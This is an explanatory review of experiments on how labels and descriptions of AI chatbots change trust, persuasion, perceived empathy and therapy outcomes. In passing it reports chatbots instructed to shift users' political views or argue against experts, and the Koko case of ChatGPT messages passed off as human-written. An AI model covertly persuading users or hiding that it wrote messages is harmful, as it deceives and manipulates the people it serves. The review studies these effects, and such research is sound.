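# How what users are told about an AI model shapes its influence over them

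## How a description can change a model's influence

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue a piece of writing. A chatbot such as ChatGPT uses such a model to answer whatever its user types. Almost everyone who uses a chatbot already knows something about it. They have seen an advertisement, a label on the screen, a news story about chatbots that make things up, or the company's account of the character it tried to give its model. Here, a *description* is anything a user learns about a model from outside the conversation.

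A description can change a model's influence on people even when the model stays the same. Two people can read the same words from the same model and form different opinions because only one was told that the model had been instructed to persuade them. Researchers study this with experiments in which everyone uses the same model and only the description differs. Some descriptions roughly halve a chatbot's influence, while others make no detectable difference. Differences in what the descriptions were about and what the researchers measured explain some of this apparent contradiction.

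### What a description can be about

The simplest description is an *AI-identity label*, a notice that states only whether the speaker or author is an AI or a human. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) put such labels on persuasive messages in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* and concluded that the labels were unlikely to change the messages' persuasiveness much.

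Other descriptions give the system a motive: it cares about you, it wants nothing in particular, it means to deceive you. Researchers at MIT and Arizona State University introduced one mental-health chatbot in these three ways, according to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*

A description of a model's aim covers what somebody has instructed it to achieve, and is easy to confuse with a description of its motive. A notice that reveals the aim is an *intent disclosure*. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), participants discussed political questions with a chatbot instructed to shift their views. Some first read that "the AI was instructed to persuade you to AGREE" with, for example, a claim about traditional family ties. Such an aim is normally in the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives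 before a conversation, which users do not usually see. Anyone with access to the prompt can therefore check whether the disclosure is true, but there is no such record for checking a claim about motive, such as that the chatbot cares.

Finally, a description can concern bias or accuracy. Orchinik and Rand began their general warning by stating that the responses of language models "aren't always accurate or balanced", then covered motives and the possibility that someone has prompted the model to persuade. Descriptions often mix several kinds of claim in this way, and an experiment that uses a mixture can show only the combined effect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed participants videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. These videos are also hard to classify, because the companion version combined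 a claim about what the system is with a suggestion that it has intentions of its own.

### How a description gets to work

A description can change a model's influence by changing how credible users think the model is. *Human or machine?*, a study of how beliefs about a text's origin affect the people who edit it, divides credibility into perceived expertise (whether the source seems able to get things right) and trustworthiness (whether it seems honest).

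The classic demonstration predates chatbots. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students short articles on four topical questions and varied only the name at the end. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The share of cases in which readers moved towards the article's conclusion, minus the share in which they moved away, was 23.0% under trusted names and 6.6% under distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss described the distrustful reader's attitude as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". The students did learn the facts about equally well from both, answering 84.0% of quiz questions correctly under trusted names and 81.5% under distrusted ones.

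Four weeks later the gap had almost disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. Hovland and Weiss suggested that readers remembered the content but stopped connecting it with its author. If the same happens with chatbots, a warning that protects someone at the end of a conversation may protect them much less a month later. Orchinik and Rand asked for opinions right after the conversation, so their results don't show whether this happens.

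Telling people that a source is an AI could make it more or less persuasive, because they might see a machine as impartial or as unreliable. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected people to see it as impartial. They had people who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory debate it with a chatbot, which they introduced to some as an AI and to others as a person. Participants who were told it was an AI rated it as less neutral than those who were told it was a person, and it changed their minds less. For news articles, the systematic review *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (2026) found 28 studies with a usable result on credibility, most of which reported either no effect of AI authorship or one that depended on circumstances.

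An *expectation effect* is a change in outcome that comes from what someone expects of a treatment, and it concerns how a person feels more than what they believe. Helpful expectation effects are called placebo effects, and harmful ones are called nocebo effects. Blease (2025), in *Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning*, cites experiments in which patients get identical treatment either openly from a clinician or without their knowledge, and the open treatment works significantly better. Blease argues that chatbots could produce similar effects, since they write fluently and confidently and people readily see empathy and competence in them. The argument is plausible, but Blease wrote that direct evidence from digital settings was still lacking.

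The third route is scrutiny. *Persuasion knowledge* is a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and how. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people build up this knowledge and use it to cope with attempts to influence them. Its examples came from advertising and selling, but *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) reports that the idea has since spread to many other fields. Someone who recognises a sales pitch starts to look for the trick and to argue back. This is a reason to expect intent disclosures to work differently from AI-identity labels, which don't reveal an attempt to persuade. An intent disclosure should add little, though, if the user had already guessed the intent.

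The last route works only in conversation. A user who has heard that a chatbot is caring may write to it more warmly, and the model then answers more warmly because it bases its reply on what the user wrote. MIT News describes such a loop in the experiment with the three introductions. Scientific American adds that the loop did not appear with ELIZA, a much simpler chatbot that follows fixed rules.

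In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) tested the second half of this loop on its own, without giving participants any special description of ChatGPT. They randomly assigned participants to praise ChatGPT, blame it, be angry with it or stay neutral while asking it to improve a public statement for a toy company in trouble. Raters who did not know the assignments scored the improvement from 1 to 5. The average was 3.70 after praise, 3.53 after anger and 2.84 after a neutral tone; the score after blame, 3.32, did not differ reliably from neutral. The writing task shows that a user's tone can alter what the model produces, though the study was small (131 people in the final analysis). On a second task, an ethical dilemma, the paper's abstract and results section are inconsistent about which emotion had which effect.

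So people who talk live with the same model may not get the same words. An experiment with a live chatbot measures the combined effect of all four routes, while one that shows everyone the same prepared text excludes the last route.

### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

Headlines about whether people "trust" AI or fall under its "influence" can refer to any of the following:

- Ratings of the model: how warm, competent, human-like or trustworthy people call it.
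- Change of opinion: how far people move on the subject under discussion. The *persuasive effect* of a message or conversation is the size of this movement.
- Reliance: whether people act on the model's answers or adopt them as their own.
- Symptoms: how anxious, depressed or in pain people are.
- The choice to use the system at all.

Chen and colleagues measured ratings and reliance in the same people. Participants who had watched the companion video credited language models with more of a mind than other participants did. All participants then answered eight hard factual questions with the help of prepared answers from an invented system called Theta. Those who had seen the companion video gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those who had seen no video. Overall reliance hardly changed, but the machine video made people less willing to follow Theta when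 its answer contradicted itself.

A warning can also reduce a model's influence on people's opinions without a matching drop in how they rate AI. In Orchinik and Rand's two experiments, warnings cut the change in people's political views by about 48%, while their trust in generative AI in general did not fall significantly. A person can keep a good opinion of chatbots and still be on guard in one conversation about one political issue, just as the students in 1951 could learn from an article in *Pravda* without accepting its conclusion.

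Patients may feel better because they expect a chatbot to help, whatever the quality of its advice, and they may enjoy talking to it even if their symptoms don't improve. High user ratings for a mental-health chatbot are therefore poor evidence of whether it reduces depression.

Experiments usually can't show whether a description affects people's choice to use a system, because participants have to read the article or talk to the chatbot. Hovland and Weiss called such participants a "captive audience" and limited their conclusions to them. Outside the laboratory, a label might drive many people away even if it has no effect on those who keep talking to the chatbot, and an attractive description might increase a model's influence mainly by drawing in more users.

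### How to read the experiments

In a randomised experiment, researchers use chance to decide which description each participant gets. Each group is called an *arm*, and the *control arm* gets no special description. With enough people, the arms should differ on average only in what the researchers told them, so a difference in outcome is evidence that the description caused it.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studied a chatbot that secretly adapted to its users' bodily signals. Participants rated it as less persuasive after learning about the adaptation. But they all learned of it halfway through the session, and people might grow less impressed with any chatbot in the second half. The authors acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two explanations.

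Hovland and Weiss had no control arm that read the articles without a named source. They could therefore measure the gap between trusted and distrusted sources, but not how much of it came from trust raising the articles' effect and how much from distrust lowering it. They suspected that distrust explained most of the gap.

In a hypothetical experiment, participants rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and rate their support again. Average support rises from 50 to 60 in the control group, and from 50 to 55 in a group that first reads an intent disclosure. The disclosure therefore halves the chatbot's persuasive effect, from 10 points to 5, although average support still rises.

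The 5-point figure is an estimate, and a *confidence interval* shows how uncertain it is. A 95% interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval for the reduction runs from 2 to 8 points, the disclosure removed between a fifth and four-fifths of the chatbot's effect, and half is the best single guess.

The invented experiment could also have a third arm, with an AI-identity label, in which support rises from 50 to 59. If the interval for the label's effect ran from a reduction of 6 points to an increase of 4, it would include zero, so the researchers would report no significant effect. That would not show that the label does nothing, because the data would also be consistent with a loss of 6 points out of 10, more than half of the chatbot's influence.

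To show that an effect is small, researchers have to decide beforehand what counts as small and then find that the interval lies inside that margin. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used this method, called an equivalence test, to show that an AI label changed a chatbot's persuasive effect by less than 3.7 points on a 100-point scale. Even without a formal test, Orchinik and Rand's interval for the change in general trust makes a large loss of trust unlikely. It runs from a fall of 2.35 points to a rise of 0.69, also on a 100-point scale.

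All of this assumes that participants took in the description. A *manipulation check* is a question that tests whether they noticed or believed what the experimenters told them. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their "human" partner was human. In the remaining sample, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 13 points with the human label and 7 with the AI label. However, they did not filter the AI arm in the same way, so chance alone no longer determined who was in which group. The people removed resembled the rest in age, education and initial belief, and the result held after adjusting for a difference in gender. But the study had not measured how easily people were taken in, and Ballot and colleagues concede that they may have kept only those "most gullible to synthetic influence". Keeping all participants in their original arms would have preserved the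 random comparison, but it would have included some who never believed the label.

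## One chatbot introduced as caring, neutral or manipulative

In the MIT experiment with three introductions, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) reported in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* that people who thought a mental health chatbot had a caring motive also found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. People do not always believe what an experimenter tells them, so randomly assigning the introductions did not randomly assign these beliefs.

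### The experiment

The researchers randomly assigned 310 people to three groups. One group read that the chatbot was an ordinary text-completion program with no motives. Another read that it had learned to be empathetic and cared about the user's well-being. The third read that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. According to Scientific American, this group was also told that the chatbot was nice only to sell a service.

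Every arm of the study received an introduction, so the neutral text has to serve as the comparison. But telling people that a chatbot has no motives might itself make them rate it lower than if they had read nothing.

About half of the participants (160) used a chatbot that ran on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The other 150 used a version of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot. Everyone chatted for 10 to 30 minutes to decide whether they would recommend the chatbot to a friend. Some talked about their own troubles, and others quizzed it to see what it could do. Afterwards they rated statements such as "The agent is trustworthy" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They also said what they thought its motive had been, based on their own experience.

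The survey did not measure changes in anxiety or depression, so the experiment can't show that a caring introduction improves anyone's mental health.

### What the introductions changed

The table gives the GPT-3 users' average ratings, from the paper's supplement. The "told" columns group people by the introduction they read, and the "perceived" columns group the same people by the motive they said the chatbot had after the chat.

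| Rating (1 to 7) | Told caring | Told no motive | Told manipulative | Perceived caring | Perceived no motive | Perceived manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.17 | 4.37 | 2.38 |
| Empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.42 | 3.67 | 2.94 |
| Effective mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.73 | 3.43 | 2.13 |
| Would recommend to a friend | 4.83 | 3.89 | 3.83 | 4.95 | 3.76 | 2.38 |

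The "told" columns group people by the introduction they were randomly assigned. People who read the caring introduction rated the chatbot 1.3 points more trustworthy than people who read the manipulative one. That gap is about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average), which psychologists usually count as a large effect. The gap in ratings of the advice's quality was about half a standard deviation.

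The caring introduction produced most of the difference in ratings. People who had read that the chatbot would deceive them rated its advice almost exactly as people given the neutral introduction did, and were about as willing to recommend it. Only their trust was clearly lower, at 3.81 against 4.59. Even this comparison is a little uncertain, because the test in the supplement shows only whether the three averages differ, not which pairs do.

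The results for trust and empathy are also the most secure statistically. The supplement reports 22 such comparisons for GPT-3, and with that many, one or two will probably look significant by chance. If the introductions had no effect, differences as large as those for trust and empathy would turn up about once in 2,000 experiments, which is rare enough to survive a strict correction for 22 tests. A difference as large as the one in ratings of the advice would turn up about once in 50, which is too often to survive that correction. The other significant results include an odd one, that people in the neutral arm felt less rushed than people in the other two arms. There was no reliable difference in how helpful or human the chatbot seemed.

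Reactions varied widely within each group. After reading the same neutral introduction, one person commented that they were "absolutely amazed by this AI", while another called it a "typical worthless attempt at a trend".

With ELIZA, the introduction made no reliable difference to any rating. Average trust was 1.83 in the caring arm, 1.88 in the neutral and 2.02 in the manipulative. Pataranutaporn and colleagues concluded that an introduction matters more when the system is more sophisticated. That may be right, but ELIZA was so bad that its scores had little room to differ. Participants in all three arms gave it more than 6 out of 7 for being repetitive and for often saying things that made no sense. ELIZA also differs from GPT-3 in almost every respect, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

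The introductions did seem to affect how ELIZA's users felt about the task. On a scale from 1 to 20, average frustration was 14.4 among people told that the program cared and 11.4 among people told that it was manipulative. People who were promised empathy may have found the program's failures more annoying, in which case a flattering description of a poor product can backfire.

### Who believed the introductions

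According to MIT News, 88% of people who read the caring introduction believed it, compared with 79% for the neutral one and 44% for the manipulative one. Ruby Liu, one of the lead authors, suggested that a warning pushes people to form their own opinion, because someone told to be suspicious may become more suspicious in general. MIT News also suggests that people may try to see the good in an AI, as they do in other people.

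Another possible reason is that participants who expected a sales pitch chatted for up to half an hour with a program that had nothing to sell, and many may have concluded that the warning was wrong. The caring introduction was easier to confirm, since a few sympathetic sentences from GPT-3 would be enough.

The exact percentages are hard to reconcile with the supplement. The average answers of ELIZA users who saw the program as caring are all multiples of 1/15, which suggests a group of 15 people. About 50 ELIZA users had read the caring introduction, so far fewer than 88% of them can have believed it, and that figure probably describes only GPT-3 users. The same method gives 16 GPT-3 users who saw the chatbot as manipulative. That is at most about 30% of those who had read the manipulative introduction, which is lower than the 44% figure. Either way, most people rejected that introduction.

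### Why perceived motive is a weaker comparison

The gap in trust between caring and manipulative is 1.3 points in the table's "told" columns and 2.8 in its "perceived" columns. The gap in ratings of the advice also grows, from 0.9 to 2.6. One explanation is that the "told" columns understate the effect of belief, because they include many people who did not believe what they read.

However, participants reported what they thought the chatbot's motive was after the conversation. Unhelpful answers might have led some of them both to decide that it was manipulative and to give it low ratings. People who are wary of AI in general might also suspect a bad motive and give low ratings, whatever they had read about the chatbot.

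The supplement gives some support to the idea that bad conversations came first. GPT-3 users who perceived manipulation rated the chatbot 3.81 on whether it often said things that made no sense, compared with 2.40 among those who perceived care. They also found it more repetitive. The introductions made no reliable difference to either rating. People who saw manipulation may have had worse conversations, or they may have judged ordinary ones more harshly. The survey can't separate these possibilities, so the larger gaps are not good estimates of an introduction's effect.

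### The feedback loop

The same difficulty affects the experiment's most striking claim, that a belief about a chatbot can make itself come true. If users who believe a chatbot is caring write more warmly and the model answers in kind, its reply strengthens their belief and their next message is warmer still. Suspicion would build in the same way in a user who expects manipulation, so two people who started with the same model would have conversations that differed more with every exchange. This shouldn't happen with ELIZA, because its fixed rules don't pick up the tone of a conversation.

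To look for the loop, the researchers used two programs to score how positive or negative each message was, then tested whether the scores rose or fell over the conversation. Among GPT-3 users who perceived manipulation, both the user's and the chatbot's messages became more negative. Among those who perceived care, the chatbot's messages became very slightly more positive, but the trend was statistically significant with only one of the two programs. These users' own messages showed no trend.

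These results only partly support the loop. Pat Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that people who think the AI is caring "become more positive toward it". They may have been more positive from their first message, but they did not become more positive as the conversation went on. The downward spiral has better support, though it was faint and seems to rest on 16 people. Even in the strongest trend, a message's place in the conversation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in tone.

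The supplement also sorts these conversations by perceived motive, so the order of events is again unclear. A conversation might go badly because the user distrusted the chatbot, or the user might report a bad motive because the conversation went badly. Sorting the same messages by the introduction people had read would be a much better test.

The ChatGPT experiment by Bernays and colleagues is separate evidence that a user's tone can change a model's answers. The MIT data lack a random comparison showing that the introduction changed how people wrote.

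In *Friend or foe?*, an ASU News interview, co-author Ed Finn said that "mistrust breeds deeper mistrust in a conversation" and that trust is very hard to regain after a bad start. The first claim fits the downward spiral, but the experiment didn't test the second, because nobody tried to win back a suspicious user.

### Newer systems

GPT-3 is now very old, and people in 2026 have far more experience with chatbots than the participants had in 2023. Several newer experiments test parts of the MIT result, but none is a direct replication because each changes the description or the task.

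*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) came closest to the original question. The study used Jackie, a character in Replika, an app for companion chatbots, which are built to sustain a personal relationship with their users. Half of the 46 participants read that Jackie offered social connection "based on their deep mind and emotion". The other half read that Jackie simulated social connection without any mind or emotion. After 15 minutes of conversation, the first group thought Jackie somewhat better suited to a close, caring connection, but no more likely to inspire or improve them. Both groups were sceptical on the whole.

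It is unclear how much of the description these participants took in. When they described Jackie in their own words, the two groups gave equally few signs of seeing a mind in it. Banks and Li improved on the MIT design in one respect, by asking people what they believed about AI minds before the conversation as well as after. People who already thought AI could have feelings later saw more potential for a close connection with Jackie. The chat can't have caused their earlier belief, but some other difference between believers and sceptics could still explain the result.

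Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, provide some support for the missing step in the loop, from description to the user's behaviour. They had 162 people read a web page and then use one of six GPT or Claude models. The page described either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same company, so some people who used GPT-3.5 had read that they were about to use GPT-5. The descriptions concerned the model's ability, not its motives, but Morabito and colleagues followed their effect through three tasks.

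Before starting, people given an oversold model expected it to be more intelligent than people given an undersold one did (5.46 versus 4.79 on a seven-point scale). The gap narrowed after they used the models but did not close. In the most open-ended task, inventing funny phrases from sets of letters, users of oversold models sent more but shorter messages and gave more orders, while users of undersold models worked with the model more as a partner. The quality of the finished work depended only on which model people had actually used.

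So a description can change how people write to a model without changing what they achieve with it. But some people in the oversold group may have sent many short messages because the answers were poor, rather than because of what they had read. A model can be oversold only if a better one exists, so this group was using weaker models on average.

Other experiments suggest that the effect of a description can fade once people use the system. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected a computer mouse to work better when they thought it had AI support. After using it, they rated it no differently from people who had not been promised AI, and they performed no better. Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this with their videos about language models. People who had watched the companion video rated the cognitive abilities of such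 models at 5.83 out of 7 if they answered straight away, but 5.41 if they first worked through factual questions with a model's answers.

The MIT participants also rated their chatbot after using it, and the introductions still affected their ratings. A mouse may be easier to judge than a chatbot. Users can tell whether a mouse works each time they move it, but they can't directly observe whether a chatbot cares, so an introduction may affect their rating of the chatbot more. None of these experiments tested that explanation.

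Chen and colleagues also provide evidence that such effects outlast the novelty of chatbots. They ran their experiment in November 2024 and again in August 2025. People were less willing to credit language models with cognitive abilities the second time, but the companion video raised their estimates of a model's mental capacities by about as much as before.

In the 2024 experiment, however, people who had seen language models presented as tools trusted their output more than people who had seen them presented as companions (4.77 against 4.31 out of 7). The MIT study asked a different question. Its participants were judging a source of emotional support, for which a caring motive is an obvious advantage. Someone who wants reliable information has less reason to value that motive, so the two results need not conflict.

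### Describing a model as warm and making it behave warmly

In the MIT experiment, only the introduction was warm. A company can also instruct the model itself to write warmly, and two studies from 2026 show that this works differently.

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show low, medium or high levels of warmth and competence. Each of 58 people tried all nine combinations. Going from low to high warmth made the chatbot seem 1.3 points more human on a seven-point scale, while competence had no clear effect on this rating. Going from low to high competence raised trust by 2.3 points, while the same change in warmth raised it by only 0.6.

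Another 57 people tried versions of a chatbot that differed in empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed that it understood the user's state of mind. When it seemed to share the user's feelings, people found it more human but did not trust it more. The MIT participants trusted a chatbot more just from reading that it cared.

These comparisons probably exaggerate what a user would notice in daily life. Each participant encountered very different versions one after another, including some that Kadambi and colleagues had deliberately made incompetent, and most participants were about 20 years old. Still, the contrast between warmth and competence is probably too large to come from the study design alone.

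*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) measured changes of mind as well as ratings. The researchers asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to judge the budget for a flood barrier in an invented city. Participants first read a recommendation from experts, then talked to a GPT-5.4 assistant that argued against the recommendation. The assistant made the same arguments to everyone, but for some people it added praise, friendly greetings and emojis, and for some it explained its points with examples from their work or hobbies.

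The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth or only personal examples made participants' loss of confidence in the experts about 7 points smaller, out of 100. An assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one. Participants noticed the warmth, but it did not change how much they trusted the assistant and had no detectable effect on their decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

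The MIT and Yazan experiments used different models, tasks and measures, so they can't show whether a warm description influences people more than warm behaviour does. That would take an experiment that varied both. There is reason to expect their effects to differ, because a description changes how people interpret the model's answers, while instructions to be warm change the answers themselves. In the flood-barrier study, the personal examples made answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and personal examples were no longer statistically significant.

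They also suggest that participants may have seen praise and personal examples as attempts to persuade. In that case, persuasion knowledge would have made them wary of an assistant that was trying to be nice. The idea remains untested because the researchers did not ask participants whether they thought the assistant was trying to manipulate them.

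## Emotional support and therapy attributed to a human or an AI

Everyone in the MIT experiment knew they were talking to a program. Experiments on emotional support usually vary whether people think a supportive message was written by a person or an AI. This belief affects how people rate the message, but its effect on symptoms is much less certain. A Swedish trial tested this in people with social anxiety and found no difference, but it was too small to rule out an important one.

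### Sympathy from a "human" and from an AI

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation of their own, and a language model wrote a sympathetic reply. The researchers told some participants that an AI had replied and others that a human had. People who thought a human had replied found the reply more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions afterwards. The difference appeared across short and long replies, different waiting times and several models.

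Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first of these studies at Stanford with 272 people. Zhao told participants that their partner was either an AI or another participant. They wrote about a recent emotional experience and waited while the partner supposedly typed. All the replies came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Participants rated empathy 0.47 standard deviations higher with the human label than with the AI label, compared with 0.34 in the original study. They also rated, from 0 to 100, how much warmth, energy and trust they felt between themselves and their partner. The average was 77.6 with the human label and 69.7 with the AI label, so even people who thought they had heard from an AI rated the exchange fairly well.

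In these studies the model wrote a new reply for each person, and participants were told whether their partner was a human or an AI before they wrote anything. Those who expected a human reader may have explained more and so received better replies, which could account for part of the gap.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, removed this possibility by preparing the partner's answers in advance. In their second study, 334 German university students exchanged answers with an unseen partner to eight personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory. The partner's answers came either from real people or from students invented by a Google model, and each kind was labelled sometimes as human and sometimes as AI. Participants then chose one of nine pictures of overlapping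 circles to show how close they felt to the partner. Average closeness was 4.17 with the human label and 3.72 with the AI label. Participants also wrote less when the partner was labelled as AI, about 182 words compared with 198.

Here the label can't have changed the partner's answers, so the gap must come from how participants interpreted them and how much they put into the exchange. But the supposed AI talked about a student's life and memories, which may have struck some participants as fake. Closeness still grew under both labels, by 1.21 points for the "human" and 1.03 for the "AI". People can evidently grow closer to a partner they believe is an AI, which matters for laws that rely on reminding users of companion chatbots that they are talking to one.

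### Understanding, shared feeling and care

Psychologists often divide empathy into understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring enough to want to help. Rubin and colleagues had an AI model write replies that each emphasised one of these. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, replies that emphasised understanding got almost the same ratings whether they were labelled as human or AI, but replies that emphasised shared feeling or care seemed more empathic when people thought a human had written them. Zhao found a similar pattern.

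This makes sense if readers judge understanding from the text itself. Someone who has just described a quarrel with their sister can see whether the reply shows an understanding of what hurt. But "I feel for you" only means something if the author can feel, and readers have to judge that from what they know about the author.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found weaker effects. They asked people to rate advice written for a friend whose relationship was in trouble. GPT-4 wrote some of the advice and people wrote the rest, and the labels did not depend on the real author. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no significant effect on any rating. In the second, 500 people saw the label on every page, with a picture of a person or a robot. Advice with the AI label scored 3.60 out of 5 for quality, compared with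 3.91 for advice with the human label. It also scored lower for shared feeling (3.08 against 3.41), but not significantly lower for understanding or care.

These results conflict with those of Rubin and colleagues less than they seem to. Festor and colleagues used a stricter threshold for significance than most psychologists do. In their first experiment, all four average ratings were lower when advice was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, regardless of which had written it. They had also removed 288 people who could not recall their instructions, which left groups of very unequal size and weakened the comparison between randomly assigned groups. Participants were judging advice meant for somebody else, so they had less reason to mind whether its author felt concern for the recipient.

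Festor and colleagues argue that the wording of advice matters more than beliefs about who wrote it. This holds in their second experiment, where the real author affected quality ratings about twice as much as the label did. People rated the AI's advice higher, at an average of 4.05 compared with 3.46 for human advice. A 2026 review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, describes the same pattern across the field, with AI text getting higher ratings for empathy but the belief that an AI wrote it lowering them.

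It is less clear whether people mark AI down or give human authors extra credit. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study in which readers rated therapy transcripts and later learned which were from real therapists. The human transcripts then scored much higher, which suggests that readers gave the therapists extra credit. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, however, unlabeled advice scored about as well as advice labeled as human. Readers may assume that a person wrote something unless they are told otherwise.

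When people can choose, many still want a human. In the four studies of *The AI Empathy Choice Paradox*, with 691 participants, people chose a human source of empathy about 60% of the time. Yet when they chose the AI, they rated its replies as better and felt more heard. Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate answer from an AI and a later one from a human. Many chose to wait, some just to have a human read what they had written, without a reply.

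### Suspecting that an AI helped

People who are told that a human wrote a reply may still suspect that an AI helped. Rubin and colleagues found that people who suspected this, even though nobody had suggested it, rated the reply as less empathic and supportive. If the suspicion caused the lower ratings, people could take less comfort in a friend's message just from wondering whether the friend had used ChatGPT.

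But the researchers did not assign these suspicions at random, and a stiff or generic reply could make someone both suspect an AI and feel less supported. Zhao looked for the same pattern and found only a weak trend that could easily be due to chance. The replication had fewer than half as many participants as the original study, so it may have missed a real effect. Zhao also wonders whether people have become more accepting of using AI to help with writing.

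### How much people tell "Sam"

How a chatbot is described might also affect how much people tell it, which matters in therapy because people need to disclose their problems to get help with them. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues with 22 adults. Each person talked to two chatbots that followed the same script and asked about subjects such as health, work and personal goals. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant.

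People wrote longer answers to Sam, found Sam more comforting, and thought Sam was more capable of feeling and acting. But they rated D12 as slightly friendlier and wrote to it in more emotional language. They trusted the two about equally.

Most participants suspected that both "Sam" and "D12" were chatbots. Laban concluded that the introduction changed people's behaviour whether or not they believed it. This is possible, because people may respond to a name and a social role out of habit. However, "Sam" had an ordinary name and was also supposedly human, and the experiment can't show which of these differences from "D12" mattered. Each person also met both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. With only 22 participants, the finding needs a larger replication.

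Other studies suggest that a human label may get people to write more without making what they write more intimate. Kleinert and colleagues found that people gave shorter answers to a supposed AI, but the share of words about oneself, emotions and other people was nearly the same under both labels. In *Digital confessions*, an experiment with 286 people, the chatbot group rated their disclosures as no less intimate than the human group did. The chatbot group trusted their partner less but also worried less about being judged, and these two reactions may partly offset each other.

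### A trial with patients

*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) tested whether a label affects patients' recovery in a trial of 263 adults in Sweden. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to question anxious thoughts and face the situations they fear. Participants worked through nine online modules in nine weeks, and most received written feedback on their exercises about once a week.

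The researchers randomly assigned participants to six arms. Four arms received feedback, and the researchers varied separately who wrote it and who participants were told had written it. The fifth arm got the modules without feedback, and the sixth waited nine weeks before starting treatment. The table shows the four feedback arms and participants' answers when asked at the end who they thought had written their feedback.

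| Actual author | Stated author | People assigned | Average belief at the end (0 = certainly AI, 100 = certainly human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 45 | 58.3 |
| Human | AI | 43 | 30.4 |
| AI | Human | 44 | 34.8 |
| AI | AI | 44 | 22.3 |

Thirteen therapists, most of them psychology students near the end of their training, wrote the human feedback. They knew that some patients would think an AI had written it, but not which ones, so they couldn't adjust their writing to the label. OpenAI models wrote the AI feedback, with instructions to match the therapists' style. A licensed psychologist reviewed every AI message before it was sent and changed none. Patients therefore read the models' unedited text, but the trial can't show how safe or effective an AI would be without that supervision.

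The design meant deceiving about half of the people who received feedback. All participants had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them about parts of the treatment, and the Swedish Ethical Review Authority had approved the plan. After the final questionnaire, the researchers offered everyone the chance to learn who had really written their feedback. Only about 20% wanted to know, so most of those misled probably never found out. Blease describes a case without such safeguards, in which the online support company Koko apologised in January 2023 for using ChatGPT to write emotional messages while letting users think that people had written them.

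### Lower expectations, similar results

Before treatment, participants expected less from an AI than from a human therapist. The researchers asked everyone they screened to rate the treatment twice, once imagining feedback from a human therapist and once imagining feedback from an AI. Credibility ratings averaged 35.0 for the human version and 30.0 for the AI version, and 74% of people found the human version more credible. Rating both versions probably encouraged people to contrast them. When asked which kind of feedback they would choose, 49% preferred a human, 13% preferred an AI, and most of the rest had no preference.

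The label made no detectable difference to how participants fared. The main measure was a social anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, where lower scores are better. Participants began at about 40. At the end, people with the AI label scored 0.73 points lower than people with the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.52 points lower to 4.06 points higher.

The label also had no detectable effect on the *therapeutic alliance*, which is the bond between a patient and whoever gives the treatment, and their agreement on its goals and tasks. Patients in the AI-label group reported slightly fewer side effects, such as extra stress or unpleasant feelings (an average of 3.9 compared with 4.2), but that difference could easily be chance. More side effects might have been a sign that the label harmed patients by making them expect the worst.

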